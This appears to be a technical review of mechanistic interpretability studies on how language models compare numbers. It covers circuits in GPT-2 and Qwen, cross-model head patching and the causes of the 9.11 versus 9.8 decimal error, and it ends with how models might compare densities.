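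The most influential features promoted large numbers. One of them was active just before the largest value in a series, whether the values were prices, percentages, measurements or dates. Other features were much narrower. One contributed only when the start year was between 06 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11, which Goodfire compares to a special-case lookup. Some features had no obvious connection to comparison. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

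These results suggest a mixture of general comparison and lookup, but they are weak evidence about GPT-2's own components. The imitation had a token accuracy of only 59%, and Goodfire selected the features from a single sentence. The feature that appeared to respond only to the year 11 was also active before many different numbers in ordinary text.

Even if GPT-2 does compare sizes, the parts that do so are not clearly separate from the parts that produce the answer. The MLPs that perform the comparison also raise the logits of "33", "34" and so on. Raising those logits doesn't help with a question like "ice or ethanol?", where neither answer is a number.

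### How Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger number

Hindupur and colleagues give a more detailed account of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the causal evidence about number codes that the GPT-2 work lacked. Their prompt gave one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The researchers studied its activations on 1,000 random pairs of these numbers, each in both orders, for a total of 2,000 ordered pairs.

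The researchers measured the effect of their patches by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test cases in which a patched model gives the answer that the proposed mechanism predicts. In one test, the source run contains 99 and 61, and the run that receives the patch contains 12 and 61. Without the patch, the model answers 61 in the second run. If the patch carries the information that the first number is larger, the model should answer 12 instead. A patch with no effect scores about 0, because the unpatched model doesn't give the smaller number.

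Most of the patches changed only one direction in the residual stream. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector in the receiving run, $\mathbf{x}^{\text{source}}$ is the vector at the same place in the source run, and $\mathbf{p}$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{p}\,\mathbf{p}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{source}} - \mathbf{x})$$

The patch changes the receiving run's vector only along $\mathbf{p}$, shifting it by the difference between the two runs in that direction.

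The comparison has four steps:

1. At the last token of the first number $y_1$, the residual stream after layer 13 encodes the number's size along a direction $\mathbf{u}$. At the last token of the second number $y_2$, it encodes that number's size along a direction $\mathbf{v}_2$.
2. Attention head 14 of layer 14 looks back from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size. It writes the copy along a new direction, $\mathbf{v}_1$.
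3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the two sizes within limited ranges.
4. MLP neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results and write the answer along a single direction.

After the second step, the part of the residual stream that matters for the comparison is a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}_1 f_1(y_1) + \mathbf{v}_2 f_2(y_2)$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. The numbers need separate directions because the model adds the results together. If both sizes lay along the same direction with the same scale, 60 followed by 10 would give the same total as 10 followed by 60. The directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are almost at right angles (the cosine of their angle is −0.08), so they form a plane in which each pair of numbers has its own point. A straight line through this plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger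 from those whose second number is larger.

Hindupur and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the distances. On a logarithmic scale, 20 is as far from 10 as 80 is from 40, because distance depends on the ratio between two numbers rather than the difference. Sasaki and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour. When models compared two quantities with units, accuracy fell sharply as the difference between the quantities' logarithms approached zero.

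A straight line would be enough to read off the answer, but Qwen uses a less direct method. An MLP neuron in this model multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and one of them acts as a gate that is nearly shut over much of the range. Each neuron therefore responds only in some region of the plane. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within their region, while others only signal that the pair lies there. If $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a region, Hindupur and colleagues describe its local comparison as

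$$C_i = \mathbb{I}(y_1 > y_2)\cdot\mathbb{I}(\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{R}_i)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The neurons in layer 15 draw on many such regions. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is, across the whole range.

This table gives the IIA of the main patches on 400 test cases that the researchers had not used to find the directions. In the first results column, the two runs differed in the first number (e.g. 99 and 61 versus 12 and 61). In the second column, they differed in the second number (e.g. 61 and 99 versus 61 and 12).

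| What the patch replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{u}$, at the first number | 0.940 | not tested |
| $\mathbf{v}_1$, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| $\mathbf{v}_2$, at the second number | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, as two patches | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane of $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, before the layer 14 MLP | 0.810 | 0.948 |
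| The answer direction, after layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

Patching $\mathbf{v}_1$ changed nothing when only the second number differed, and patching $\mathbf{v}_2$ changed nothing when only the first did, so each direction carries only one of the two numbers. The researchers also set the two coordinates in the plane by hand, using values typical of the numbers 15, 25, ..., 95, and the model's answers changed as predicted.

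To identify the comparator, Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs contributed to the effect of the patches. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top twenty both when the first number differed and when the second did. Patching the plane again while holding these twelve at their pre-patch values significantly reduced the IIA. Much of the information about which number is larger therefore passes through about 0.03% of the neurons in the two layers. These twelve are the best candidates found so far for a comparator that another task might share.

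Some of the evidence is less secure. The researchers found $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and the answer direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it gives the predicted answers. This search can find a direction that changes the output but that the model doesn't normally use. It can also overfit. With only 16 training examples, one direction scored 1.000 on those examples and 0.688 on new ones, so the researchers switched to 128. A second search for $\mathbf{u}$ from a different starting point gave almost the same direction, which is reassuring. Oddly, though, patching $\mathbf{u}$ alone changed the answer as predicted in 94% of cases, while replacing the whole vector at the same place, which includes $\mathbf{u}$, did so in only 7%. Something else in that vector must counteract the change, and the four-step account doesn't include it.

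### Why the output is a position

The patch from 60 and 10 that made Qwen choose 3 over 10 carried a position ("the first one"), not a value. Some mistakes in the patched runs make this even clearer. In one case, the source run contained 55 and 70, and the receiving run contained 55 and 33. The researchers replaced the whole vector at the last token of the second number, and the model answered 30. Qwen reads one digit at a time, so the patch affected only the second digit of 33. The model seems to have selected the second number and then copied its digits, taking the 3 from the untouched token and the 0 of 70 from the patched one.

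With three numbers, the model computes at each number after the first whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 50, this would give "yes" at 70 and "no" at 50. The "no" at 50 doesn't indicate where the maximum is. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suspect that the model finds the most recent "yes", but they have not worked out how the head does this.

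A position is a much more reusable result than a value. "The maximum is 60" helps only if the answer is a number, but "the first one" can pick out a number, a name or a whole phrase. If the comparator worked out that ice, the first option, has the larger density, a later head could copy the word "ice" from that position without any information about density, and the comparator would not need to produce the names of substances. In GPT-2, by contrast, a second task with different answers would need at least new output weights.

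Because of this property, a shared answer direction would be weak evidence of a shared comparator, since a question that doesn't compare magnitudes, such as "Lima or Quito?", could use the same direction. The twelve neurons would still need a separate test.

It is also unclear whether the signal indicates that the first number is larger or that it is the answer, because every prompt asked for the maximum. Prompts that ask for the minimum would separate the two. If the signal marks the larger number, a later component has to reverse it for questions such as "Which is less dense?", but if it marks the answer, the comparator itself must depend on the wording of the question.

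### Do other models use the same circuit?

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student research workshop, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for comparison circuits in six models from three families. They asked questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". Each model was right at least 98% of the time.

For each question whose answer was yes, the researchers swapped the numbers to make a second question whose answer was no. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the "yes" run into the "no" run. The table shows how far the strongest head moved the model from "no" toward "yes", where 1 would be the whole distance.

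| Model | Layer of the strongest head | Effect of the strongest head | Effect of the next strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the four Qwen models, the strongest head is between 61% and 67% of the way through the network. The residual stream clearly separated "yes" questions from "no" questions only after that layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding the main direction of a head's output back to that output shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" almost in proportion to the amount added, and often flipped the answer. In the Llama and Gemma models, the two kinds of question were already separable some layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues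 conclude that Qwen models compute the comparison in a few heads, and that the other families spread it more widely and start earlier.

The difference between model families isn't entirely clear-cut. Gemma has no head that stands out, but Llama's strongest head stands out from its next strongest more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference, since the reported token positions imply that Qwen and Gemma both split a four-digit number into four tokens, while Llama splits it into two.

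Another problem with the claim that the Qwen heads generate the comparison is that the researchers patched these heads at the last position of the prompt. If the residual stream there contains no sign of the answer before layer 18, a head in that layer may have either computed the answer or copied it from another position. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned version of one of the six models, the answer is already available at the second number after layer 15, so the heads that Bhardia and colleagues found could belong to the answer readout. The prompts leave the same possibility open. They always ask whether the first number is greater, so a signal for "the first number is larger" can't be told apart from a signal for "Yes". Adding some questions such as "Is 1923 < 1987?" would help separate the two.

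Other circuits do seem to recur across models. *Successor Heads* describes attention heads that move a number, month or day to the next in its sequence, and reports them in models of various designs with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Comparison could still be less uniform, because a model can compare numbers in many ways. Even two training runs of the same model might produce different mechanisms. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit from one model as definitive until researchers have found it again after retraining from different random starting points.

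A test of the hypothesis must therefore examine decimals and densities in the same model, and a positive result in Qwen would be weak evidence about Llama or Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues propose checking whether the greater-than signal extends to comparing objects by size or weight, but have not yet done this.

### From two-digit numbers to decimals and densities

The four-step account covers one model and one task, finding the largest of two or three two-digit whole numbers. For three-digit numbers, Hindupur and colleagues repeated only the analysis of how the model encodes each number, and patching $\mathbf{u}$ gave an IIA of 0.80 to 0.86. They didn't test decimals or densities.

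The patching tests used only pairs of two-digit numbers that had different first digits and were at least 10 apart. The model can also order 61 and 68, but these tests don't show that it uses the twelve neurons to do so. They also don't show whether the neurons encode the whole number or only its first digit. The minimum gap between the numbers matters because 9.8 is only 1.08 times 9.11, and no pair in the patching tests had a ratio below about 1.1.

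If the model placed 9.11 and 9.8 in the plane according to their values, the same neurons might order them correctly, provided that the neurons' regions extended to numbers below 10. If it placed 9.11 further out than 9.8, a comparator that worked correctly would still give the wrong answer. Nobody has reported where Qwen places decimals, and the known errors with them have several possible causes.

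A logarithmic code would suit densities well because it depends on ratios, so 81 and 92 are as far apart as 0.81 and 0.92. But neurons that respond only within certain ranges might not respond to numbers below 1, unless the model encodes 0.92 much as it encodes 92. When the prompt states both densities, the comparison made at the second figure would pick out that figure, but the model would still have to connect it with the word "ethanol".

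If the prompt doesn't state the densities, head 14 would have to find a size at the end of the word "ice" and copy it to the end of "ethanol". This is conceivable, since El-Shangiti et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found that models compare remembered facts such as birth dates using information they encode along linear directions. To test whether the density of ice lies along $\mathbf{u}$ by layer 13, a researcher could read that direction at the word "ice" and at the names of a few hundred other substances.

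## Why models misorder decimals

In July 2024, asking which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11, became a popular way to show chatbots making mistakes. Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, had posted examples on X. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI all answered 9.11. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports the same error from two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Doubao. Baidu's chatbot got the answer right by comparing the fractional parts, and Tencent's by working out that 9.11 minus 9.9 is negative. ChatGPT and Kimi switched to the right answer when users added "in terms of numerical value" to the question.

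A model may give the wrong answer when comparing two decimals because it encodes one of them badly, because it encodes both well but orders them wrongly, or because it orders them correctly but reports the wrong one. Only a fault in the ordering would be strong evidence about a mechanism the model might also use to compare densities.

### Do current models still make the error?

Leading models now get the famous question right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an informal poll on an AI company's website, all four models answered "No", including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, those three and a fourth model all answered "Yes". Since the right answers differ, always giving the same answer can't explain the results. But each poll is a single question, the models wrote out their reasoning (typically by rewriting 9.9 as 9.90), and they may well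 have seen this question in training.

The best recent figures for comparison without written reasoning come from *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models built to choose an answer immediately. The models scored between 93.3% and 97.5% on 240 number comparisons across eight levels of difficulty. These overall scores don't show how the models did on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

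*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, claims that state-of-the-art models frequently fail at elementary comparisons, and gives 9.11 > 9.9 as its example. That example looks out of date for leading models, but it is harder to say whether they are equally reliable on less famous decimals when they must answer without reasoning first. Research into the causes mostly concerns small open models released between 2023 and 2025, because researchers can inspect their activations.

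### Reading: tokens, digits and strings

The survey treats the error as a failure to map written numbers onto internal codes that keep them in order of size, which it attributes to tokenizers that turn the "11" of 9.11 into a single token. Tokenization can't be the whole cause, because Gemma 2 models appear to take digits one at a time, yet Gemma-2-2B-IT does very badly on decimals, as described later in this section. A model's tokens also don't determine how it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight large models, of which only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro read single digits. The other six included GPT-5, whose successor, GPT-5.5, had no trouble with Opper's questions.

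A model may also break numbers into digits internally, whatever its tokens look like. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read each digit of a whole number as a position on a circle. The digit $t$ sits at

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

Reading each digit separately and joining the results recovered 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Reading the whole value from a single circle with 2,000 positions worked less than 1% of the time.

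To test whether Llama uses these codes, Levy and Geva changed them while the model completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 375 into 325. These edits gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Editing a linear code for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama therefore seems to use digit codes, though probably alongside something else, a possibility Levy and Geva allow for.

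Digit codes don't by themselves predict the decimal error, although *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* cites them as an explanation of it. A model that compared 9.11 and 9.8 digit by digit from the left would get the right answer, because 1 is less than 8 in the first decimal place. The error would arise if the model lined up the digits after the decimal point from the right, as whole numbers require. If Llama encodes "11" as one ten and one unit, and "8" as eight units, 11 comes out larger. To avoid this, the model has to use the decimal point to match the 8 with the first 1. This is only a conjecture, since Levy and Geva tested no decimals.

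*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) found that models treat numbers partly as text. The researchers asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. One depends on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. The edit distance from 100 to 200 is 1, the same as from 100 to 101.

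On average, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The balance between the two measures changed with context. Edit distance alone explained about 16% when numbers appeared in the prompt as int(911), which in programming marks a whole number, and 31% when they appeared as str(911), which marks text.

This mixture can lead to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, such as 785 parts per million when one tube contained 685 and the other 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the option that looked more similar, here 685, in 37% of such questions, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. GPT-4o was also one of the models that picked 9.11 in July 2024. The researchers tested a version from August, but it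 still seems that a model can misorder decimals even when it is almost free of this bias.

A model that treated decimals purely as text would do well on the famous question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. "9.11" comes before "9.8" in alphabetical order because they first differ at the third character, where "1" precedes "8". The Gemma study began with the idea that the model compares decimals as strings, but dropped it when the two kinds of question produced opposite errors.

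Some other readings of "9.11" put it after 9.8. Chapter 9, verse 11 comes after verse 8, September 11 comes after September 8, and version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a research lab, described evidence for this kind of confusion while demonstrating Monitor, its tool for inspecting neurons. Neurons associated with Bible verses, the September 11 attacks and gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) contributed to the error in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on comparisons by 21 percentage points. This fits with the fact that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected their answers when users specified numerical value, since doing so rules out verses and dates.

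Stray associations may cause other simple mistakes. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a user of the tool describes asking Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry". Llama answered zero, and the user found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can stand for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is a single anecdote, so it is only weak evidence for the idea.

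### Comparing: close values and the length heuristic

Even if a model reads both numbers correctly, they may be too close for it to order reliably. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithms of numbers from seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordering pairs of numbers by the probes' readings was no better than guessing when the larger number was less than about 1.15 times the smaller (a base-2 log ratio below 0.2). The numbers 9.8 and 9.11 are that close, and so are the densities of ice and ethanol.

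The noise in a probe isn't necessarily noise in the model, but the models Sasaki and colleagues tested were also less accurate on close pairs, and tended to do worse still when one quantity was metric and the other imperial. But when Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time if that was the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If closeness were all that mattered, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest. Perhaps the effect of the size of the difference was hard to see because most of these pairs look nearly identical as strings.

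Closeness alone would cause errors in both directions, but models in 2024 kept choosing 9.11. A plausible explanation is that when the comparison signal is weak, other influences decide the answer, such as a familiar date or a preference for one of the possible answers. This would also explain why several unrelated repairs appear to work. If the two answers are nearly balanced, removing any one influence that favors the wrong answer might be enough to change the outcome. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the repaired part caused the error.

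The length heuristic, which treats the longer number as larger, is the best-known of these influences. It never fails on ordinary positive whole numbers of different lengths, which makes it a useful rule for a model to learn. A related rule, treating the digits after the point as a whole number, also puts 9.11 above 9.8. But it correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.05, because it reads "05" as 5, while the length heuristic ranks 9.05 higher.

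If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used either rule consistently, it would make many more mistakes than *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* reports. The paper tested five pairs in a prompt format that made the model misorder 9.8 and 9.11. Llama correctly ordered 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25, though both rules get all three pairs wrong. This suggests that something particular to 9.8 and 9.11, such as an association with September 11, explains the error better than a general rule does. Verses explain less, because 8:7 and 8:12 are also possible verses. However, Llama also misordered the remaining pair, 10.9 and 10.11, which has no similarly famous association, and five pairs are too few to conclude much more.

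### Answering: a bias towards "Yes"

The blog post in which divyanshsinghvi blames a readout biased towards "Yes" describes a short personal project on Gemma-2-2B-IT, which took about 15 hours of research by the author's account. Its results are still useful because they show how easily an answering bias can look like a failure to compare.

Every prompt had the form "Is a > b?", and the model could answer only "Yes" or "No". There were 500 pairs of each kind, and the two decimals in a pair always had the same whole part. The table gives the model's accuracy, separated by the correct answer.

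| Kind of pair | True answer "Yes" | True answer "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of equal length | 100% | 5% |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99% | 71% |
| Whole numbers of equal length | 99% | 74% |
| Strings of different lengths | 13% | 85% |
| Strings of equal length | 27% | 76% |

These figures imply that the model said "Yes" to about 97% of the questions about equal-length decimals and 93% of the others. Someone who tried only "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" would therefore conclude that the model misorders decimals, but would think it handles them perfectly if they tried only "Is 9.8 > 9.11?" instead.

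The length heuristic isn't the main problem here. When the answer was "No", the model did worst on decimals of equal length, such as 9.11 and 9.18. Length gives no cue in these pairs, and treating the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the right order. The confusion people usually mean when they talk about 9.11 therefore doesn't explain these errors.

The author then looked for the layer where the answer goes wrong. At each layer, he projected the activations onto the direction that separates the output scores for "Yes" and "No", and took the sign as the model's answer so far. Accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 23, reached 80 to 90% just before the end, and fell in layer 25, the last layer. Accuracy improved when he replaced the last MLP's output with the previous MLP's output. Most other replacements at that point had no effect or lowered accuracy.

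The post describes this as the last layer corrupting correct knowledge, but the explanation may be simpler: a change in the model's overall bias towards "Yes". This bias faded across layers 20 to 23, and accuracy peaked where it disappeared. In the last two layers the bias returned and accuracy fell. Layers 23 and 25 may contain much the same information about which number is larger, with the threshold between the two answers better placed in layer 23. The post's plots support this, because the activations for true and false comparisons of numbers were still clearly separate in the last layer.

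A similar doubt applies to the experiment in which the author ablated 50 of the last layer's 9,216 MLP neurons. For each neuron he estimated a contribution to the margin between "Yes" and "No":

$$c_j = h_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the vector it writes into the residual stream, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the margin, which measures how much the margin changes when the stream moves in each direction. A neuron counted as harmful if it tended to push towards the wrong answer. Switching off the 50 most harmful neurons brought a substantial gain, especially for decimals of different lengths and whole numbers of equal length. Switching off about ten brought a smaller gain. The results were similar when neurons chosen on one part of the data were tested on another.

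But nearly all the model's errors on numbers were wrong answers of "Yes", so neurons that push towards "Yes" whatever the numbers are would receive the worst scores. Removing them could raise accuracy in the same way as subtracting a constant from the score for "Yes", without improving how the model compares numbers. The lists of harmful neurons give some support to this explanation. Of the 30 most harmful neurons for equal-length decimals, 27 were also among the 50 most harmful overall, and the count was the same for equal-length whole numbers. For decimals of different lengths, as in the famous question, the count was only 17.

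### Would a common "Yes" direction look like a shared comparator?

The same post claims that the model has a shared comparator for most kinds of number, which would be valuable evidence for the hypothesis if it held up. For each kind of pair, the author averaged the activations over prompts whose true answer was "Yes" and subtracted the average over those whose true answer was "No". For kinds $A$ and $B$ this gives two vectors, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_B$, and their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

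$$\cos(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A, \boldsymbol{\Delta}_B) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}_B}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}_B\rVert}$$

The post's alignments of more than 0.85 are cosines of this kind. But its prompts have the same weakness as those of Bhardia and colleagues, because "Yes" always means that the first number is larger. Each difference vector therefore contains both the result of the comparison and the model's preparation to output "Yes".

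A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose decimals and whole numbers have entirely separate comparators, whose outputs lie along unrelated directions $\mathbf{q}_A$ and $\mathbf{q}_B$, and that both kinds of question also produce a common "Yes" signal along $\mathbf{r}$. If all three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A = a\,\mathbf{r} + b\,\mathbf{q}_A, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Delta}_B = a\,\mathbf{r} + b\,\mathbf{q}_B, \qquad \cos(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_A, \boldsymbol{\Delta}_B) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

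When $b$ is 0.4 times $a$, the alignment is 0.86. A model with one comparator and a model with two could both produce this figure. A shared "Yes" direction would be enough to explain it, at least in the late layers, where the model is preparing its answer.

Questions of the form "Is a < b?" would help tell these apart here too. A control set of yes-or-no questions without magnitudes, such as whether Lima is the capital of Peru, would show how much alignment comes from the answer alone. If the control questions also scored 0.85, the answer alone would explain the alignment, without a comparator. The strings in the table can't serve as this control, because the model mostly got the true ones wrong.

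The lower alignment of about 0.6, for whole numbers of different lengths, is also weaker evidence of the length heuristic than the post suggests. In those pairs the longer number is always larger, so averaging over true and false comparisons leaves a strong length component in the difference vector. In decimals, length presumably has little to do with whether a comparison is true, so that component averages out. The vectors would then point in different directions even if the model represented length but didn't use it to compare numbers. The low alignment shows that the model represents length, but not that it uses length to compare whole numbers or decimals.

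### Format, and the heads of layer 10

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, by Gustavo Sandoval of New York University, reports that the prompt format can determine whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct orders 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. The model was always wrong when the format labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", but always right in a plainer format ending in "Answer:".

Sandoval copied the output of layer 10's attention heads from the successful run into the failing one. This corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong. Doing the same with layers 9 and 11 had no effect, and copying whole layers, including their MLPs, produced gibberish. According to the paper, any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, seven were never enough, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that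 even heads handle numerical comparison.

That would be the most specific claim in this literature about where decimals are compared, and there are several reasons not to rely on it:

- **The trials.** Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely token. Repeating one prompt a thousand times then gives a thousand copies of one result, and the narrow confidence interval in the paper means little. The paper also says that it tried every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That comes to more than six million runs, against a stated total of a little over 3,000.
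- **The prompts.** The main text treats the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that fails. An appendix prints the same format as the prompt that works.
- **The scope.** The paper states that the repair works in 80% of the decimal pairs it tested. Its results show the error in only two of the five pairs, and a successful repair in one, 9.8 and 9.11.
- **The numbering.** The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. One could renumber them all and have the same model, so there is no obvious reason for a division between odd and even.

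At layer 25, the token "9" was the model's top prediction in the successful format, with a probability of 22.2%, compared with 0.3% in the failing format. Sandoval takes layer 25 as the point where the model commits to the right answer. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", so the higher probability could equally mean that the model was about to output a number rather than a word such as "both".

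No independent replication appears to exist, and the paper covers a single model. An appendix lists error rates for other models, such as 25% for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 95% for Pythia-160M, but these come from ten runs per model at temperature 0, and ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The same appendices describe an attempt to correct the answer by steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but it failed completely. Most of those neurons had nearly the same activation in both formats. Sandoval takes this to mean that the model also needs them for correct comparison, but they may have had little to do with the error.

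The claim that wording can determine the answer remains credible, and it agrees with the effects of "in terms of numerical value" and of int(911). Sandoval's formats don't show which stage the wording affects, because they also differ before the numbers. A better test would use two prompts that differ only after the second number. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at both numbers would be the same in each prompt, and any difference between the answers would have to arise at later tokens.

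### Sizes that models encode but do not report

The strongest evidence that a model can represent which number is larger and still answer wrongly comes from questions in mixed notation. Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, in prompts that began with one solved example. The seven open models were right between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Linear probes, trained on 8,000 pairs and tested on 1,600 others, identified the larger number from the models' activations with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 70% of the questions correctly, while the probe of its activations was 98.9% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations aren't public, answered 94.2% correctly.

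If a model's activations at the last token of the prompt encoded both sizes separately, a linear classifier could find the larger number by subtracting one size from the other, even if the model hadn't compared them. Yuchi and colleagues found that in four of the seven models, the classifier was much better on close pairs than any method that relied on estimated sizes or on an estimate of their ratio. This suggests that those four models had already computed which number was larger. It doesn't show that they use the result, because the researchers didn't test this by changing activations.

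Some of the gap between probes and answers comes from a bias toward one answer position. Given one solved example in which the correct answer came second, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second option, regardless of the values. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama-2-7B chose the first option every time, and Mistral-7B shifted the same way to a lesser extent. All the models improved when given five examples in which the position of the correct answer alternated. Even so, the open models stayed close to chance on pairs that differed by less than about 7%, where GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored 75 to 85%. The researchers ran the probes on prompts without any example, so the probe scores and answer scores aren't strictly comparable.

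Yuchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that their seven models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This seems to contradict the results above, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is one of the seven. The choice of pairs probably explains the difference. The numbers in their main dataset have between two and nine digits before any decimal point, so two of them seldom share a whole part, and the digits after the point seldom matter. If the footnote's result came from similar numbers, hardly any pairs would have resembled 9.8 and 9.11.

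Fine-tuning on mixed-notation questions closed most of the gap, raising average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the training also rewarded the model for making the order easier for a probe to read, the average reached 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with this addition. Before any fine-tuning, the models whose early layers encoded size more accurately also gave better answers. The errors may therefore not come entirely from how the models produce answers, because some sizes may become clear only in layers too late for the model to use.

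When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary decimals and scientific notation together, one direction in Mistral-7B captured more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms of both. When they trained it on one notation and tested it on the other, the figure fell to 56% or 34%, depending on which notation they used for training. A probe trained on both notations can find what they have in common, but one trained on a single notation also picks up features peculiar to it. A density that the model must recall, such as ethanol's, differs from a written decimal even more than 5.7 × 10² does, because it never appears in the prompt. A probe trained only on written decimals could therefore misread the density even if the model encoded the two partly in the same way.

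## How models compare densities and other physical properties

To answer "Which is denser, ice or ethanol?", a model needs two densities that the question doesn't give. It has to identify each substance, sometimes from a name that covers several tokens, and retrieve its density rather than another property, such as its boiling point or price. Because a comparator works on sizes, the model also has to put both densities into a form that the same components can use.

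The last step is harder for density than for many other attributes. Texts almost always give Albert Einstein's year of birth as 1879, but the density of ice may appear as 0.92 g/cm³, 920 kg/m³ or about 57 pounds per cubic foot. A model that recalled 920 for ice and 0.81 for ethanol couldn't compare the two numbers directly, even though both are correct. Some materials also have a range of densities. A table in *OmniMatBench* (2026), a set of test questions in materials science, lists silicone rubber at 0.99 to 1.50 g/cm³, so it can be more or less dense than the clear plastic PMMA, at 1.19.

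### Stored verdicts

A model can skip all three steps if it has memorized the answer. Many texts mention that oil floats on water, and a model that has learned this can output that water is denser without representing either density.

A model can use memorized comparisons to order only some pairs of substances by density. Ice floats on water and ethanol is less dense than water, but these two facts don't determine whether ice or ethanol is denser. Sometimes a model could combine comparisons, such as inferring that mercury is denser than oil because oil floats on water and water floats on mercury. This takes some reasoning but doesn't require an internal representation of magnitude.

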